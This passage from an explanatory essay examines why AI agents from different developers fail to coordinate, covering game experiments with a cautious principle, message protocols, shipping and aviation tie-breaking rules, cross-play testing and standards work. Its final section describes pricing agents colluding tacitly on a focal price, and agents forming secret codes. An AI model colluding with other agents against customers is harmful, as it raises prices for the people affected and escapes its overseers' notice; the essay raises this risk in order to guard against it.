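Alice can benefit from the principle even if Bob's developer has never heard of it. Once she removes the wall, any competent partner can name the animal he sees. A shared code for the light would help more, but only if both developers adopted it.

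### The price of playing safe

The same text did harm in other games. These results come from text agents playing with copies of themselves:

| Game | Model | Average score: without / with the text | Failures: without / with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated signalling | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 / 50 | 4% / 0% |
| Repeated signalling | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 / 50 | 16% / 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 / −15.9 | 14% / 30% |
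| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 / −13.7 | 10% / 10% |

In the repeated game, Alice can reveal the correct lever in every round, which earns 5 points each time, or build a code with Bob that earns 10. With the text, both models always revealed the lever. This stopped the failures, but Grok lost almost half its score. This is under-coordination, which means not forming a convention that would have worked.

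Even strangers could average 90 over ten rounds instead of 50. Suppose Alice shows a square in the first round and Bob guesses what it means. He is right half the time, so the round is worth 0 on average, but both players can infer from the reward what the square meant. If they keep that meaning, they earn 10 in every later round. Guessing once therefore averages 10(*T* − 1) over *T* rounds, compared with 5*T* for always revealing the lever, so it is better if there are at least three rounds.

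Some partners will still give the two shapes other meanings. DeepSeek's program used them for "same as last time" and "changed". When programs written by different developers' models played the repeated game, the text raised their average score from 25.5 to 36.2. Scores rose for partners that tended to clash but fell for partners that could build a code together.

In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. One player has to go first, but it could be either, so the text rules out any fixed choice. With the text, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, but its average score improved greatly because it failed in a different way. Each collapse deducts 1,000 points, and the original average over 50 games is consistent with about seven collapses. A single collapse with the text would have lowered the average to −20 or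 below, and the actual average was higher, so there were none. Instead, both copies sometimes waited too long for the other to step onto the bridge, which for robots on a real bridge would be clearly better than a collapse.

Hayler and colleagues prefer under-coordination to over-coordination because over-coordination can fail catastrophically. That seems right when a mismatch is harmful and a safe option exists. But the text can disrupt a convention that already works. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, most programs had found the same alphabetical code and averaged 9.5 points with other developers' programs. With the text, the average fell to 7.1, below the 8 that safe play offers. Some programs had switched to the safe move while others kept the code, which probably explains the drop.

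The lookup function from the introduction has no obvious safe option. Returning a list and returning a dictionary are both arbitrary, so the text rules out both. Claude would have to create a safe option, perhaps by returning an object that works with either kind of access, which would require extra code.

### Searching for better wording

Hayler and colleagues also automated the search for a text. GPT-5.4 revised candidate texts over 20 steps, for example by adding or removing a point. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for the games Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a critic model changed the programs to comply with each text. The search then measured how well separately written programs worked together and kept the texts that no other text outdid across the two games.

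The winning text is about a third as long as the hand-written one. It tells an agent to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might plausibly make, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one particular unstated reason. When Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent with copies of itself, it did better with this text than with the hand-written one. Programs written by different models also worked together slightly better, but programs written separately by the same model did not. Neither text raised scores in the smaller version of Hanabi, so the search has not yet produced a general solution.

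### What a message format settles

Developers have made more progress on a common way of exchanging messages. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for laboratory instruments, describes the two best-known existing protocols. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to connect a model with tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents with each other. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

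According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardises four things. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task has an identifier and a state, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is what the task produces. These let an agent follow its partner's progress, but it cannot see the partner's model, memory or plan.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, show what such a format can leave open. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share this record:

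| Field | Value | Buyer's reading | Supplier's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| order_item | coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
| delivery_date | 03-07-2026 | 7 March | 3 July |
| quantity | 18 | 18 bags | 18 crates |

Both agents can read the record without an error, so neither has a reason to ask about it. The mistake becomes apparent when no coffee arrives in March. Writing the day first works as well as writing the month first, so the confusion over dates is miscoordination in the narrow sense. A stricter format could require the name of the month and a unit for every quantity, but someone has to anticipate each ambiguity. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations agree on the meaning of important terms, such as "delivery" and "authorise payment", and on whose reading counts in a dispute.

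Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 protocols in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most handle message delivery and structure well but do little to help agents agree on meaning. A human travel agent booking a flight to Springfield will ask which Springfield the customer means. Current protocols can carry that question, but they include no standard step that prompts an agent to ask it. Some protocols of the 1990s defined meanings formally, but their hand-built vocabularies proved too rigid and too laborious to maintain, which helps explain why newer designs leave meaning to the agents.

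A2A can settle roles when one agent delegates a task to another, but not when two agents of equal standing both wait or both start. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols, including A2A and the Model Context Protocol, and found that none had a procedure for voting or for referring a group's decision to a person. Voting would not help two agents that disagree, because the result would be a tie. One of the five, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, lets agents make, accept, reject and counter proposals, which would be enough for Claude and Codex to settle a data format. Developers could add similar rules to A2A as extensions, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had done so by mid-2026.

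### Rules from shipping and aviation

Transport engineers and regulators have already dealt with the problem of assigning roles. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* compares AI agents with ships, which rely on common methods of communicating and avoiding conflict. Under the international collision regulations, two motor vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard, their right. If their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way. Crews can follow both rules without exchanging messages, because turning to starboard is a convention they share and the crossing rule assigns roles using a difference they can both see.

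When two airliners come too close, each one's collision-avoidance system selects a climb or a descent and transmits its choice so that the other can select the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Every aircraft has a different address, so this always breaks the tie. Two copies of an AI agent could divide roles in the same way if each had its own identifier and could see the other's.

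Such a rule works only if everybody gives it priority. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. One crew descended, as its collision-avoidance system instructed. The other crew also descended, because it obeyed an air traffic controller instead of its own system, which had instructed it to climb. The collision killed all 71 people on board. An AI agent could face a similar choice between a shared rule and an instruction from its own user.

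Aviation is also an easier case because its systems choose between very few manoeuvres and regulators can require airlines to install those systems. Driverless cars could similarly follow a public rule for which car reverses in a narrow street. That would prevent the mismatch between the Claude and GPT tunnel programs, each of which had a sensible rule of its own. Coding involves far too many choices for one general list, but a project's developers can write down its conventions in the instructions that all its agents read.

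### What joint testing would measure

Developers could find out where their agents clash by testing every pairing and putting the scores in a cross-play table, like the researchers in the previous two sections. They would also have to allow for unequal skill, which can lower a mixed pair's score without any clash of habits. If both agents must do their part and their mistakes are independent, the expected success rate of a mixed pair is

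√(success rate of two A agents × success rate of two B agents)

For the strong and weak agents in the previous section, this gives √(0.81 × 0.25) = 45%. If the mixed pair succeeds in only 30% of tasks, the 15-point shortfall suggests a clash. The formula assumes that copies of the same agent don't clash with each other. When they do, the expected rate is too low, and the test may miss a clash between the two different agents.

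Anyone who can pay for access to the models can run such a test once the models are public. Hayler and colleagues spent about $1,000 on access for all their experiments. The cross-developer results in the previous sections came from research studies, though companies may also run tests that they don't publish. A platform such as GitHub would be well placed to run such tests, since it already hosts agents from three companies and has realistic tasks for them.

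Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations whose agents share a system should agree to joint evaluations in a shared test environment that resembles real use. They have buyers, suppliers and similar organisations in mind, but model developers could do the same. The RoboCup drop-in competitions show that separate groups will submit their agents to a common test, at least when the prize is a ranking.

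Keeping the results up to date would take many runs. With five agents and two roles, the table has 25 cells, and a new release of one agent changes nine of them. On *CooperBench*'s 652 tasks, that means 5,868 runs per release. A smaller test of 100 tasks per cell would need only 900, but near a 50% success rate its margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, too large to detect losses as small as the 3 points that Tessera and colleagues found in mixed teams. Hayler and colleagues faced the problem of updates when Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer available for one of their later experiments. They replaced it with Grok 4.5 and ran all the pairings again.

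### Standards bodies and the 2026 governance memo

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols, and fund research on agent security and identity. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on identifying agents and controlling their access.

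In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) lists many of the bodies working on AI standards, including ISO, IEEE, and the main standards groups for the web (W3C) and the internet (IETF). Flanagan finds less duplication between W3C and IETF than one might expect. Much of this work concerns identity, access, discovery and data exchange. These are useful foundations, but they do not determine which convention an agent should follow when several are equally good.

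The Cooperative AI Foundation addressed interactions between agents more directly in a memo that it announced in September 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and recommends action in five areas:

| Area | Proposal | Possible use against coordination failures |
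|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and registries of models | An agent could look up its partner's known conventions |
| Evaluate | Tests and sandboxes with several interacting systems | Testers could measure cross-play |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Operators could stop a deadlock early |
| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | Developers could learn about clashes that tests missed |
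| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and procurement standards | Customers could ask for cross-play results before they buy |

The last column is an inference. The foundation's announcement lists conflict, collusion and adversarial influence as risks to test for, but not miscoordination. An ID alone would also be of limited use. GPT-5.2 became bolder, but no better at signalling, when it had information that its partner was a copy. An agent would need records of how a particular partner behaves.

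The memo does not bind anyone, but people who write standards have shown interest. The chair of the European committee on AI standards was on the panel for a follow-up seminar, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). In August, 25 people from AI labs, universities, standards bodies, regulators and industry attended a separate workshop. Proposals in AI Frontiers that drew on that workshop include agent IDs and "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release. These cards could include cross-play scores.

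### Secrecy, competition and collusion

Companies could take part in joint tests without revealing their weights or training methods, since a tester needs only to run the agents. Finding the cause of a failure is harder because, as Reid and colleagues point out, each organisation's logs stop at its own boundary, so each sees only half of what happened. Testing before release is also delicate because it gives an outsider access to an unreleased model. An independent tester could run both agents and report only the joint results.

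Competition law restricts some agreements between rival companies. An open technical standard that any developer can adopt is generally legally safer than a private exchange of product plans or prices. A standards body or independent tester could help companies agree on a standard without sharing such information, although they might still hesitate if the legal limits are unclear.

Companies may also disagree about which convention to adopt, because each would prefer that the others do the work of switching. If the agents' goals differ as well, the developers first need to agree on what counts as a good joint result. In their 2020 working draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché suggest agreeing on a formula that combines everyone's payoffs. They add that several policies may tie for the best score under the formula, so the agents could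 still fail to coordinate.

A more serious objection is that agents that coordinate easily may also collude, a risk that Hammond and colleagues list alongside miscoordination. For example, two shops' pricing agents could keep prices high without exchanging a message by settling on the recommended retail price as a focal point. The agents would be coordinating much as they would when choosing the same data format, but the shops' customers would pay more.

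The hand-written principle offers little protection against price fixing. It discourages arbitrary signals, which might make secret codes less likely, but agents could still coordinate on a recommended retail price because it is not arbitrary. Joint tests should therefore include some games in which the agents ought to compete. Narrow agreements also carry less risk than general training in predicting a partner's choices, because a rule about date formats or reversing cars would do little to help agents fix prices.
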